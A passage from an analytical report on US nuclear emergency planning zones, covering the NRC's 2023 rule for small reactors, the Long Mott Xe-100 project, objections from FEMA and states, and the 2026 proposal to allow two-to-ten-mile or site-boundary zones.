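The applicant can exclude the gradual loss of cooling by showing that 40 hours is enough time. The applicant must still consider the pipe break with an intact containment, but its dose is too low to require a zone. The break with a failed containment is excluded because even the upper estimate of its frequency is below the cut-off. The reactor therefore needs no offsite zone, although two of its three accidents would expose people at the boundary to more than 1 rem.

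If the upper estimate for the worst accident were 2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 9 × 10⁻⁸, the applicant would have to consider putting that accident back into the analysis, and the zone might then extend several miles. The guide's last check should also flag this reactor, since an accident just below the cut-off has fifty times the dose of one just above it. But the guide does not say what should happen to the zone when analysts find such a jump. They could add a safety feature, lower the cut-off, or argue that the other layers of protection are good enough.

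#### What the result should match

The guide says the chance of exceeding 1 rem at the edge of the new zone should be consistent with the 1978 task force's results. The task force estimated the chance of doses above the protective action guides at ten miles as 30 percent if a core melted, but only 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, so the comparison can be made with either figure.

Suppose a reactor damages its core once in ten million years and always exposes people at the site boundary to more than 1 rem when it does. Its yearly chance of causing such a dose is 150 times lower than the task force's figure, so it easily passes on that comparison. But it clearly fails when the comparison is the chance of such a dose given core damage, which is 100 percent instead of the task force's 30 percent.

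The guide's wording mostly favors the comparison that starts from core damage. It refers to conditional probabilities, and under it, doses from "most core melt sequences" should stay within the guides outside the zone. That would prevent an applicant from relying on rarity alone at this step, but it does less to prevent this earlier, when the applicant decides which accidents are likely enough to include.

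### Long Mott: rare accidents or small releases

A reactor may qualify for a small zone because its severe accidents are very rare or because they would release very little. Long Mott, a plant planned for Calhoun County, Texas, would use technology meant to limit the release. Its four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors, designed by X-energy, would each produce 200 megawatts of heat and together supply electricity and steam to Dow's chemical works at Seadrift.

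The NRC staff's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026), completed in October, recommends that the commissioners make the safety findings needed for the permit. Its abstract does not give a planning zone. At the construction permit stage, an applicant using the 2023 rule needs only a preliminary analysis with a proposed radius, because the design is still preliminary.

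Long Mott could have requested a smaller zone without the new rule. The older rule allows case-by-case zones for reactors that are gas-cooled or produce less than 250 megawatts of heat, and the Xe-100 meets both criteria. Fort St. Vrain, the gas-cooled plant with a five-mile zone, produced 842 megawatts, slightly more than Long Mott's four reactors combined. The older rule gave no formula for the distance, whereas the new one explicitly allows it to shrink to the site boundary.

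The argument that releases would be small depends on the fuel. Each Xe-100 holds its uranium in tiny particles with ceramic coatings designed to keep the fission products in at very high temperatures. These particles provide much of the containment that a building provides at a water-cooled plant. Unlike a hole in a building, which can let out most of what is inside, one cracked particle releases almost nothing. A serious release would require something that damages a great many particles at once, such as a manufacturing fault or air reaching hot graphite.

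The second possibility is the accident that the commissioners asked about in 1993 for the MHTGR. If the applicant calculates that the dose at the boundary stays below 1 rem even when air gets in, the zone is small because the fuel releases little. An applicant who leaves the accident out as too unlikely is relying on a frequency estimate to justify the small zone, however good the fuel is in other accidents.

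The staff's evaluation covers a probabilistic risk assessment and a mechanistic source term, a calculation of how much material would escape from the fuel and the plant in a particular accident. Both therefore matter to the safety case, but the evaluation's contents do not show how much each contributes to the size of a zone. A reviewer could find out by calculating the zone twice, once with the frequency cut-off and once with the excluded accidents included. Applicants who follow the guide will already have those accidents in their results.

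The two arguments can be wrong for different reasons. Engineers can test much of the case for small releases before a plant opens, by heating used fuel in a furnace and measuring what escapes, but they cannot observe a frequency of one in ten million years. The small-release argument can still be wrong, for example if factory-made fuel is worse than the samples, but unlike the frequency argument, it does not depend on having thought of every way an accident could begin. It also fits the 1978 reasoning better.

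Long Mott would also be close to a large chemical plant. The 2023 rule requires an analysis of any nearby facility whose hazards could interfere with the emergency plan. A toxic cloud from a neighboring plant, for instance, might keep operators from reaching their posts or make it dangerous to send people outdoors. The hazards the staff evaluated include explosions, fires and toxic materials.

### What a site-boundary zone removes

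Schrader, in *NRC Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies*, a presentation by an NRC specialist, separates plants with onsite duties only from plants with onsite and offsite duties. The position of the zone's edge decides which group a plant belongs to:

| Requirement | Zone extends offsite | Zone ends at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the accident and notify responders | Yes | Yes |
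| Recommend protective actions to offsite authorities when needed | Yes | Yes |
| Train outside fire, police and medical crews who may come to the site | Yes | Yes |
| Describe how authorities would keep contaminated food and water from the public | Yes | Yes |
| Submit state and local radiological plans | Yes | No |
| Provide a public alert system and advance information | Yes | No |
| Estimate evacuation times | Yes | No |
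| Plan how to project offsite doses and share the results | Yes | No |
| Include offsite organizations in exercises | Yes | No |
| Obtain FEMA's findings on the offsite plans | Yes | No |

A plant with no zone has the same duties as one with a site-boundary zone, except that it has no boundary to describe. In both cases the NRC must still make its finding of reasonable assurance before it issues a license, but it does so without FEMA. It relies on the plant's plan and on general confidence in state and local governments.

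Operators must be able to recommend that a county shelter or evacuate its residents, but nobody has to estimate in advance how long an evacuation would take or install a way to alert people quickly. Operators must also assess radiation in and around the plant, but they have to plan for offsite dose projections only if the zone is larger. A careful operator might prepare these things anyway. Otherwise, the county would have to work out how to follow the recommendation after receiving it.

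The staff strengthened the requirements after the 2020 proposal. The proposal would have required only plants with offsite zones to offer site training to outside responders and to keep the emergency plan and its contacts current. The final rule requires every plant to do both.

The result can also depend on the site boundary, which the NRC guide defines as the line beyond which the operator does not own, lease or otherwise control the land. Two identical reactors could have different duties if one operator controls land out to half a mile and the other only to a quarter of a mile. Using this boundary is a reasonable way to limit public exposure, since the operator can clear its own land, but it means an operator can buy land instead of doing offsite planning.

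#### What the drills test

Older rules judge a plant largely by whether its written plan meets sixteen standards. Section 50.160 instead judges how well the staff perform. In drills and exercises they must show that they can:

- recognize and classify an accident, and bring the plant back to a safe condition
- protect workers and recommend protective actions to offsite authorities
- reach the right people, inside and outside the plant
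- keep a clear chain of command through changes of shift
- do everything necessary with the staff on duty until others arrive
- measure radiation, releases and damage to the core
- decide when it is safe to go back in
- find their own mistakes and correct them

Staffing is especially important because some developers plan to run several modules from one control room with fewer people than a large plant has. Each operator sets performance targets for every quarter and keeps two years of results. In the guide's example, the score is correct responses divided by opportunities, so a crew that classifies 19 of 20 simulated accidents correctly would score 95 percent.

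Such scores can reveal weaknesses that are not visible in a written plan. But with a site-boundary zone, state and local governments do not have to participate, so the scores measure only the plant's side of the response. Unlike the rules for large plants, section 50.160 sets no interval between exercises after the first. The first must take place within two years before the plant receives its operating license or, under the other licensing route, loads fuel.

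### What the savings count

The NRC estimated that the rule would save the nuclear industry and the NRC itself a combined net total of $7.98 million to $14.9 million, across everyone expected to use it. The lower figure discounts future savings at 7 percent a year, which makes a dollar saved in 20 years worth about 26 cents today. The higher figure uses 3 percent, which makes that dollar worth about 55 cents. The range does not reflect uncertainty about how many reactors companies will build.

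The NRC also expects the rule to reduce paperwork by an average of 548 hours per submission under one of its two licensing routes and 200 hours under the other. It lists a more predictable licensing process as another benefit but does not give it a dollar value.

The total covers only the industry and the NRC. It leaves out what states and counties would save by not preparing offsite plans, and any extra harm to the public if an accident happened without one. If severe accidents are as rare as developers calculate, the expected extra harm is small and leaving it out hardly changes the total. But if the calculated frequencies are far too low, the harm could exceed the savings many times over. The total therefore doesn't show whether the rule is worthwhile, because that depends on the disputed accident frequencies.

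### Whether general disaster plans are enough

Nearly everyone who commented accepted that a smaller or safer reactor could have a smaller zone. In Baran's account, FEMA and the state agencies were comfortable with zones of less than ten miles that varied with the design. They objected mainly to ending the zone at the site boundary, because responders would then have only an all-hazards plan, the general plan that a state or county uses for floods, fires and other disasters.

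FEMA told the NRC in July 2020 that such plans would not be adequate for a real nuclear accident. It expected an improvised response to be poorly coordinated and to miss necessary actions. It also doubted that governments with no experience of radiological planning would work together effectively, and pointed out that their ability to do so would be untested without full exercises. New Jersey thought it imprudent to assume that a general plan could be scaled up for a radiological accident. The Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, which represents state radiation officials, warned that local governments might lack the expertise.

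The NRC replied that the skills needed in an emergency are not specific to radiation. Every state has an emergency management agency, and since the 1980s the federal government has built national systems for coordinating disaster response. The NRC would advise state and local officials. It also noted that it does not require dedicated offsite plans for research reactors, fuel factories or stores of spent fuel.

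USNIC, ClearPath and Third Way had made the argument from low frequency more directly in their 2019 paper. They said that formal offsite plans would be unnecessary because accidents with serious effects outside the plant would be extremely unlikely, and that the remaining risk would be comparable to that of many other industrial sites. The NRC calls its rule "consequence-oriented", which suggests a focus on the effects of accidents rather than their likelihood, but the rule allows arguments based on both.

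The NRC's reply is partly convincing, because clearing roads, opening shelters and broadcasting warnings are much the same in a chemical fire and a reactor accident. But a radiological accident also involves less familiar decisions, such as whether people are safer indoors or on the road while a plume passes. An emergency plan settles these decisions before an accident happens.

The comparison with research reactors is weaker. Research reactors now operating produce at most 20 megawatts of heat. The standard guidance on their zones covers reactors up to 50 megawatts, and zones for larger ones are decided case by case. The new rule allows a single module to produce up to 1,000 megawatts. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed to the limited operating experience with new designs and to differences between commercial plants and research reactors. It called emergency preparedness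 "the last line of defense" and wanted FEMA to remain involved wherever the zone ended.

The NRC also cited an existing provision as evidence of its confidence in local officials. It comes from rules the NRC revised during the Seabrook dispute, which cover licensing a plant when state or local governments refuse to take part in planning. In such cases, though, the company prepares an offsite plan that officials can follow if they have to. A site-boundary zone has no such plan, so the provision is better evidence that officials would be willing to act than that they would be ready to.

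#### Who should decide

Baran proposed a compromise in which a commercial plant could have a site-boundary zone only if the NRC, FEMA and the host state all found in writing that the offsite response at that site would be adequate in a severe accident. This would require evidence about each site's disaster plans instead of relying on general confidence in such plans. A well-prepared county could pass without sirens or a ten-mile plan.

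The proposal would also give the state a veto over the zone, though not over the plant. This would remove much of the benefit for developers who want a site-boundary zone so that their license does not depend on the surrounding governments. The final rule did not adopt the proposal. FEMA keeps its general authority to help states prepare for disasters, but the license does not depend on its opinion of the offsite response.

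Tribal governments have a more explicit role than before, but only if the zone extends beyond the site boundary. In that case, the applicant must submit the radiological plan of any federally recognized tribe that has chosen to take part in FEMA's program with its own plan. If the zone ends at the site boundary, a neighboring tribe is in the same position as a neighboring county. Dorman noted that the rules for large reactors did not always mention tribes and said the staff would consider changing them.

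### The other objections

Michael Casey, who headed FEMA's Technological Hazards Division, wrote that the NRC had not supported its claim that the new method protects people as well as a ten-mile zone does. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, went further, telling Utility Dive that the proposal was "based on a fallacy" because even the ten-mile zone was inadequate for existing reactors.

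The NRC answers that officials would begin protective actions at similar doses under both rules, so the public would receive similar doses. This is persuasive for accidents the applicant included in its analysis, but for those it excluded, officials would have the same threshold and no dedicated plan for acting on it. Lyman's criticism raises a separate question, because a zone could be too small for large reactors and still be larger than necessary for a reactor with a twentieth of the fuel.

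The Department of Energy (2020) told the NRC that it fully supported the proposal because it would "properly credit" the safety features of advanced designs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes advanced reactors, also strongly endorsed the proposal in its *Comments in Support of New Alternative Emergency Preparedness Requirements* (2020). A fixed ten-mile zone gives designers no reward for a reactor that would release less in an accident. But a five-mile or two-mile zone would also reward them, so this argument supports scaling the zone more strongly than it supports ending it at the site boundary.

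Several narrower disputes concerned what the rule itself should require:

| Objection | The NRC's position | What the final rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Baran and New Jersey wanted it to address accidents at several reactors on one site | The guide tells applicants to consider them | Leaves the matter to the guide, which is not binding |
| Baran and state officials wanted offsite exercises every two years, as at large plants | Operators should choose an interval that gives staff enough practice | Sets no interval |
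| FEMA and Baran wanted to keep a planning zone for contaminated food | Federal and state agencies can now trace and remove food anywhere | Requires a description of those capabilities, but no zone |

Practice is the hardest of these to leave to operators. New Jersey argued that regular exercises reduce delays and errors, and that they let officials meet before they have to work together in an emergency. An operator's own drills cannot provide that if county officials do not attend.

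On food, the NRC cited three national recalls: spinach contaminated with *E. coli* in 2006, eggs with salmonella in 2010, and an injectable drug contaminated with fungus in 2012. FEMA objected that in all three cases the product had already reached the public and people had been injured or killed. The examples show that authorities can remove a contaminated product, but not that they can stop it from being sold.

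The NRC's argument is stronger than its examples suggest. Food poisoning investigators often have to trace the source from sick patients, while a reactor accident has a known location and starting time. According to the guide, officials can tell farmers downwind to use stored feed before anyone has tested the milk, and they don't need a planning zone to do it. Federal teams that did not exist in the 1970s can help with sampling and advice. Officials also have more time to respond to contaminated food than to a passing plume, so the case for improvising is stronger for food than for evacuation.

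Baran had warned in 2020 that the proposed planning, which he called "flimsy by comparison" with existing requirements, could lead to smaller zones for existing reactors. His comments appear in *No emergency planning zones for SMRs?*, published that year by Beyond Nuclear International, a group that opposes nuclear power. The 2023 rule excluded existing large reactors, but its reasoning does not depend on size. If projected dose, likelihood and timing are the right basis for a zone, the owner of a large reactor can argue that its zone should no longer be fixed at ten miles.

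## The NRC's 2026 proposal to extend smaller zones to all reactors

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance within 18 months. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package covering almost every stage of a plant's life. Its emergency planning provisions would let every reactor, including the large ones now operating, use the 2023 rule, and would replace the ten-mile zone with a range of about two to ten miles. A reactor below 300 megawatts thermal (MWt) could have a zone ending at the site boundary without a dose calculation.

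The order did not specifically require smaller zones. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that three parts of the package respond directly to the order: limits on design changes during construction, numerical thresholds for safety assessments, and longer license renewals. The NRC staff added emergency planning and other reforms. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026) that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

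In 2023 the NRC excluded large water-cooled reactors from the smaller emergency planning zones. A separate executive order told agencies to find and change regulations that keep competitors out of the market, and the NRC now lists this exclusion as one of them.

### What would change

| Subject | Rules in force | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the 2023 framework | Small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and certain facilities that do not generate power | All of these and large water-cooled reactors |
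| Usual zone for a power reactor | About 10 miles | About 2 to 10 miles |
| Site-boundary zone | The applicant must justify it with an analysis | Available below 300 MWt without that analysis; others must still justify it |
| Contaminated food and water | A 50-mile zone, except under the 2023 framework | No zone, but the plan must describe how to protect people |
| State, local and tribal plans | The applicant submits them if the zone extends offsite | The applicant consults these governments and describes the contact |
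| Evacuation time estimates | New estimate after each census, and sooner if population growth adds enough delay | New estimate after each census |

An existing plant would need a license amendment to switch to the 2023 framework, which emphasizes performance in drills. Plants could also keep the older planning standards. If a plant kept them and had a site-boundary zone or no zone, it would agree with the NRC on which detailed requirements it still had to meet.

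Applicants would no longer submit state and local plans. They would have to make sure offsite authorities know the possible consequences of an accident, and consult them on protective measures and the extent of any zone. If the zone extends offsite, the NRC would still consider FEMA's findings on the offsite plans. FEMA would not judge the consultation.

The proposal would end the fifty-mile food zone for every reactor, as the 2023 rule did for reactors that use that rule. The NRC argues that the fifty-mile distance predates digital mapping and drones, which help officials find contaminated land.

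One change would strengthen the rules by requiring every plan to describe suitable actions to reduce doses "within and beyond the EPZ or site boundary". An operator whose zone ends at the site boundary would therefore have to describe how to protect people outside the site. The text does not require anyone to install sirens, estimate evacuation times or rehearse with the county for that purpose.

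The NRC is also considering less frequent exercises. Large plants now hold one every two years and must cover a full set of skills over eight years. The agency asked for comments on holding exercises every three or four years, which could lengthen the full cycle to 16 years. It acknowledged that this might leave responders less proficient, especially where turnover is high. With an exercise every four years, a county emergency manager who served three years might never take part in one.

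### Choosing between two miles and ten

The proposed rule gives no formula for choosing a distance within the new range. As now, the size would depend on local emergency needs and capabilities, population, terrain, roads and political boundaries. An applicant who wanted a zone of less than two miles for a reactor of 300 MWt or more would have to submit an analysis using the two criteria of the 2023 rule. The criteria would still be joined by "and", the wording Commissioner Baran had objected to.

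A two-mile zone covers 4 percent of the area of a ten-mile zone. According to the 1978 task force's curves, a core melt is more than twice as likely to cause doses above the protective action guides at two miles as at ten. Those figures make a two-mile zone at a large plant hard to justify, and the NRC relies on newer research instead.

The amount of local consent required would depend on whether the plant already has a license:

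- The owner of a licensed plant would have to document that the state, local and tribal authorities concerned had agreed to the new zone, and then obtain the NRC's approval.
- An applicant for a new plant would have to consult those authorities but would not need their agreement.

Seabrook's owner was still applying for an operating license when it sought a one-mile zone in 1986. Under the proposed rule, it would have had to justify such a small zone with an analysis and consult Massachusetts, but the state could not have blocked the request by refusing to agree. The plant's current owner would need both New Hampshire and Massachusetts to agree to the same change. The rule would protect communities that already have a ten-mile plan, but give less say to those around future plants, where officials have no experience of radiological planning.

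### The studies behind the new range

The NRC argues that research since 1978 shows the task force's analysis was too cautious. It cites two large research programs and four narrower studies.

The first program, the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, simulated severe accidents at existing plants in much more detail than the Reactor Safety Study had. In its 2012 results for two plants, the accidents unfolded more slowly and released much less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated, and the risk of early death was close to zero. These results are the best evidence for a shorter distance because, like the 1978 curves, they concern what happens after a core melts.

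However, the analysts generally simulated only accidents with an estimated frequency of at least one in a million per reactor-year, or one in ten million if the release bypassed the containment. The results therefore cover only the more likely severe accidents. The main calculations also assumed that people within ten miles would evacuate under the existing plans. That assumption partly explains why the calculated risk of early death was low, but not why the releases were slow and small.

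The second program, the Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project, is a full risk model of a site with two reactors, including accidents that affect both. The NRC cites the project's margin between the calculated risk and the agency's quantitative health objectives, which limit a neighbor's added risk of early death or fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from other causes. Such a margin can exist because accidents are mild or because they are rare. If rarity is the main reason, the margin is little help in judging how far a dangerous dose would reach.

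The four narrower studies have more limited bearing on the size of the zone:

- A 2013 study developed a way to rank the parts of an emergency program by importance. It found that having a formal program reduced the total dose to the population at two representative plants, which supports planning but does not identify the best distance.
- NRC staff in 2019 examined which inputs most affect calculations of zone size.
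- A 2022 study by Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research laboratory, explored improvements to the models used to study protective action recommendations.
- Garcia and Clavier, in *Dose Exceedance Distance Sensitivity Based on Parametric Uncertainty*, a Sandia report of July 2025, varied the inputs to MACCS, a computer code that models how a release spreads and what doses it causes. They measured how much this changed the distance at which the dose exceeds a given level.

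The NRC concludes that the studies "combined" support a zone of generally no less than two miles and no more than ten. It does not explain how they lead to a minimum of two miles rather than three or five. The sensitivity studies show how much a calculated distance can change, which helps in deciding how much margin to allow, but they do not determine how much risk a zone should cover.

For reactors below 300 MWt, the NRC refers to analyses with cautious source terms that suggest a very low risk of "acute doses offsite", meaning doses high enough to cause early illness. It adds that many laboratory reports and journal articles on small and advanced reactors show no need for extensive zones. The list of documents supporting the emergency planning changes includes none of these reports or articles, so commenters could not easily check which designs and accidents they covered.

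The reference to acute doses also leaves out small-reactor accidents that would not cause early illness beyond the fence but could still expose neighbors to 5 or 10 rem, enough for officials to advise them to shelter or leave. The NRC accepts this because it wants to reserve prompt, predetermined action mainly for accidents that could cause acute harm. For lower doses, officials would use measurements and forecasts during the accident to decide what to do, which could avoid the harm of an unnecessary evacuation.

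The agency cites EPA guidance that allows this approach "if the facility operator is able to provide prompt off-site dose projections". But the 2023 rule does not require an operator with a site-boundary zone to plan how to project offsite doses, and the NRC does not describe any change to that. A plant could therefore use the more flexible approach without having planned how to make the projections it depends on.

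### Why a boundary at 1 rem is uncertain

The NRC writes that for doses below 25 rem, the inherent variability in the calculated distance "can be on the order of kilometers". It adds that for zones smaller than two miles, the variability may be at least as large as the zone.

Low doses are harder to place because dose usually falls more slowly with each additional mile as the plume spreads. Wadayama, Narukawa and colleagues, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Japan's nuclear regulator, explain that several processes shape the curve of dose against distance, each following either a power law or an exponential decay. A simple power law is enough to show the effect. Suppose the dose is proportional to the amount released and falls with distance raised to the power 1.5:

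*dose = constant × release ÷ distance^1.5*

Suppose also that the best estimate puts the 1-rem distance at 4 miles, but the true release could be three times larger or smaller:

| Release | Distance to 1 rem | Distance to 25 rem |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the estimate | 1.9 miles | 0.2 miles |
| Best estimate | 4.0 miles | 0.5 miles |
| Three times the estimate | 8.3 miles | 1.0 miles |

The same error roughly doubles both distances, which moves the 1-rem distance by more than four miles (about seven kilometers) and the 25-rem distance by half a mile. A boundary drawn exactly where the model gives 1 rem therefore suggests much more precision than the model has.

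The error can still matter when the distances are short. Suppose a small reactor has an estimated 1-rem distance of 0.3 miles and a site boundary at 0.4 miles. It passes the dose test. With three times the release, the distance would be about 0.6 miles, which is past the site boundary, and the plant might need an offsite plan.

The NRC proposes to deal with this by treating 1 rem as a screening value, rather than by adding a margin that extends the zone to the largest reasonably likely distance. If no accident would cause a dose above 1 rem outside the site, the applicant can show that no zone is needed. If some accidents would, the applicant considers their likelihood and timing, and whether people would need prompt, predetermined protection. The agency writes that the zone criteria are "not design criteria or dose limits", and that applicants need not prove that doses beyond the zone will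 always stay below 1 rem.

This is a reasonable objection to drawing a precise line, but it does not favor a smaller zone over a larger one, because the true distance may be longer or shorter than the estimate. It also supports broad standard distances, such as two, five or ten miles, that do not change whenever someone revises a model. The proposed range is a step in that direction. But the site boundary is a poor standard distance, because it depends on how much land the operator controls, and at a small site it leaves little room for error.

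### The 300-megawatt threshold

The proposal would raise the older 250-MWt limit for case-by-case zones to 300 and attach a specific outcome to it. The text reads: "For reactors with an authorized power level less than 300 MW thermal", the zone "may be established at the site boundary". The answer for many plants depends on whether the limit applies to each reactor or to the whole site:

| Plant | Heat per reactor | Heat per site | Below 300 MWt per reactor? | Below 300 MWt per site? |
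|---|---|---|---|---|
| One original NuScale module | 160 MWt | 160 MWt | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve original NuScale modules | 160 MWt | 1,920 MWt | Yes | No |
| Six of NuScale's larger modules | 250 MWt | 1,500 MWt | Yes | No |
| Long Mott, with four Xe-100s | 200 MWt | 800 MWt | Yes | No |
| Clinch River, with one BWRX-300 | About 900 MWt | About 900 MWt | No | No |

The proposed rule's wording suggests that the limit applies to each reactor. The NRC's explanation refers to "facilities" below 300 MWt, which in ordinary English could mean whole plants. But NRC regulations define a nuclear reactor as a "utilization facility", so "facilities" may mean individual reactors here. The 2023 rule avoided this ambiguity by adding "per module" to its limit of 1,000 MWt. The new text contains neither those words nor a limit for the whole site.

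If the limit applies to each reactor, a plant with twelve original NuScale modules could have a site-boundary zone without an analysis. A BWRX-300 would need an analysis to get the same zone, even though it would produce less than half as much heat as the twelve modules together. This is reasonable if no accident can seriously damage more than one module. But an earthquake or the loss of a shared pool might damage several. The threshold does not account for this, and an applicant who relies on it does not need the multi-module analysis that the 2023 guide calls for.

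Raising the limit from 250 to 300 MWt would especially help NuScale, whose larger module produces about 250 MWt and so does not qualify under a rule for reactors producing less than 250. Under the new limit, a NuScale plant could have a site-boundary zone without using the sizing method that took the company seven years to develop and get approved.

#### What power measures and what it leaves out

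Power is a reasonable measure of how much radioactive material a core contains, and it is easy to check. Unlike with the methods discussed earlier, an applicant cannot pass a power threshold by underestimating the frequency of an accident or dividing accidents into finer sequences.

But lower power alone does not justify ending the zone at the site boundary. A 300-MWt reactor has about a tenth of the heat output of a large one. If both released the same share of their radioactive material and the power law above applied, a dose that reached ten miles from the large reactor would reach about two miles from the small one. To shorten that distance to a quarter of a mile, the release would have to be about 250 times smaller than the large reactor's. Lower power would account for a factor of 10, and the remaining 25 would have to come from better fuel, a stronger containment or slower accidents.

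Some designs, such as the Xe-100 with its coated fuel particles, may well achieve that. But the threshold covers every reactor below 300 MWt, whether it uses coated particles, conventional fuel rods or molten fuel. It also excludes larger reactors with excellent fuel unless the applicant makes its own case.

The NRC recognizes the problem and asked commenters whether design features other than power, or features of the site, should determine when a reactor below 300 MWt needs further analysis. It also asked whether some fuels or containments could make a detailed analysis unnecessary for other designs. Requiring applicants to do a simple calculation of the dose if the containment failed would address much of the problem, without requiring them to estimate how often the containment would fail.

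The BWRX-300 would fall under the general range instead, so TVA's two-mile plan for Clinch River would no longer need an exemption. To end the zone at the site boundary, TVA would still need a case-by-case analysis or the exemptions it received in 2019.

#### Smaller zones and closer neighbors

The same package would relax the rules on where reactors can be built. The American Nuclear Society's summary, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, explains that the current criteria suit large sites for water-cooled reactors and that the changes would accommodate more kinds of reactor. A plant could use less restrictive siting rules if an accident without mitigation would produce a dose below 25 rem at the edge of its exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the operator controls.

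Suppose an accident at a 250-MWt reactor would give someone at the site boundary 20 rem. The reactor would qualify for the lighter siting rules, and its power would qualify it for an emergency planning zone that ends at the site boundary. People just outside the fence could receive several times the dose at which officials recommend protection, and the county would have no dedicated plan for them. For such a reactor, the new rules would weaken both the distance and planning requirements and rely more on the reactor's engineering.

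### How the proposal treats rare accidents

For zones set case by case, the NRC issued a draft guide for comment, DG-1430. It would revise the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors*, the guide that accompanies the 2023 rule. The NRC describes three main additions:

- clearer advice on which accidents to include, with attention to attacks and severe earthquakes
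- ways to allow for uncertainty in the distance at which a dose occurs
- advice on deciding whether people need prompt, predetermined protection

Including severe earthquakes closes the gap the staff found in NuScale's first method. Attacks pose a different problem, because their likelihood depends on people's decisions rather than equipment failure rates.

Another part of the package could affect the zone indirectly. The executive order called for "determinate, data-backed thresholds" focused on credible risks, and the NRC proposes to use such thresholds to define the events a plant must consider. A design basis event would be a starting event, such as a pipe break, whose frequency reached a threshold acceptable to the NRC. A rarer starting event would be a beyond design basis event if its frequency reached a lower threshold "for credibility", or if a regulation specifically required it.

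If a credibility threshold removes a starting event from a plant's safety analysis, the zone calculation might never include it. The threshold would apply only to the event that starts an accident, so it would exclude less than the same cut-off applied to complete accident sequences. A pipe break expected once in 1,000 years would remain in the analysis, even if the full accident, in which every safety system then fails, were a one-in-100-million event.

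The NRC explains the zone more cautiously. It describes emergency planning as a way to deal with remaining risk and allow for "uncertainty and unknowns in the design and operation of the facility". This reasoning resembles the defense-in-depth argument for an offsite plan. It is somewhat at odds with a zone that ends at the site boundary for new designs, because engineers have the least operating experience with them.

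### International and Finnish zones

The NRC says its range agrees with the standards of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It cites the IAEA's precautionary action zone, where authorities act before a significant release begins in order to prevent severe early injury. The IAEA recommends a radius of 1.9 to 3.1 miles for reactors above 1,000 MWt and 0.3 to 1.9 miles for those between 100 and 1,000 MWt.

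That is only the inner of two zones. Around it, the IAEA recommends an urgent protective action planning zone, where authorities prepare in advance to shelter or evacuate people quickly once plant conditions or measurements call for it. The IAEA's 2007 guide on emergency preparedness suggests an outer radius of 5 to 30 kilometers, or about 3 to 19 miles, for both sizes of reactor:

| Reactor power | IAEA inner zone | IAEA outer zone | NRC proposal |
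|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 MWt | 1.9–3.1 miles | 3–19 miles | Generally 2–10 miles |
| 300 to 1,000 MWt | 0.3–1.9 miles | 3–19 miles | Generally 2–10 miles |
| 100 to 300 MWt | 0.3–1.9 miles | 3–19 miles | Site boundary allowed |
| 10 to 100 MWt | None | 0.3–3 miles | Site boundary allowed |

The present ten-mile zone falls near the middle of the IAEA's range for its outer zone. The low end of the NRC's proposed range matches the IAEA's inner zone, but the proposal has no second zone beyond it. A US plant with a two-mile zone would have to describe actions outside that zone, but responders would not have to prepare there to the standard the IAEA recommends for its outer zone. For reactors between 100 and 300 MWt, a zone ending at a site boundary less than 0.3 miles from the reactor would be smaller than even the IAEA's range for its inner zone.

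The IAEA distances are suggestions, and countries may adjust them after analyzing a particular plant, so a smaller US zone would not necessarily breach international standards. But under the IAEA's general requirements for nuclear emergencies, governments must also consider very unlikely events and events that designers did not take into account. An analysis that excludes rare accidents altogether is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

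Finland is a closer comparison because companies there want to build small reactors near cities to supply heat. Its regulations used to set a protective zone of about 5 kilometers and an emergency planning zone of about 20 kilometers. In 2024 its regulator, STUK, removed the fixed distances and allowed zones to depend on the plant. Each applicant now has to justify its distances, and STUK reviews the case, whereas the NRC's proposal would automatically give reactors below a certain power a zone that ends at the site boundary.

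Finland also limits the combined frequency of all large releases from a reactor to less than one in two million per year. This avoids the main weakness of NuScale's sequence-by-sequence threshold. But the limit still relies on calculated frequencies, so Finnish regulators could also underestimate the risk if the calculation omits an accident sequence.

### Reactions and current status

The industry had been preparing its own approach before the NRC published the proposal. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Request for NRC Review and Endorsement of NEI 24-05* (2026), released in February, asked the agency to endorse the trade association's method for risk-informed emergency planning. If the NRC agreed, applicants who needed a case-by-case analysis could have an industry method as well as the agency's own guide.

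The NRC held comment periods on eight proposed rules in July and August. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, issued on September 3, described "an extraordinarily busy summer" for the agency and everyone who follows its work. State emergency agencies, many with few staff for nuclear matters, had to consider the zone changes at the same time as the other proposals. The emergency planning provisions also took up only about 20 pages of a very long document.

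The new proposal strengthens the doubts that FEMA and several states had raised about relying on general disaster plans, because a reactor below 300 MWt could have an emergency zone that ends at the site boundary without first showing that its releases would be small. FEMA's complaint about losing the food zone would apply to large plants too.

Critics of nuclear power have long argued that the zone should be larger. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service's *Briefing Paper on Emergency Preparedness at U.S. Nuclear Reactors*, written after the 2011 Fukushima accident, contrasted the ten-mile US zone with the NRC's advice that Americans in Japan leave if they were within 50 miles of the damaged reactors. About 120 million people, or a third of the US population, lived within 50 miles of a US plant. The comparison shows that officials may want to act far beyond ten miles, but it doesn't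 show that they need equally detailed plans for the whole area. If the prepared zone reached only two miles, they would have fewer existing preparations to extend.

Power Magazine reported that Nieh told reporters on July 1 that the commissioners would review a final rule "around the end of this year or perhaps early next year". The executive order's deadline passed in November 2026, and the emergency planning changes were still a proposal in early December. The final rule would take effect 30 days after publication. Applicants for new reactors could then use the smaller distances immediately, but large plants would keep their ten-mile zones until their owners obtained local agreement and a license amendment.

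## How far a very low calculated accident frequency can be trusted

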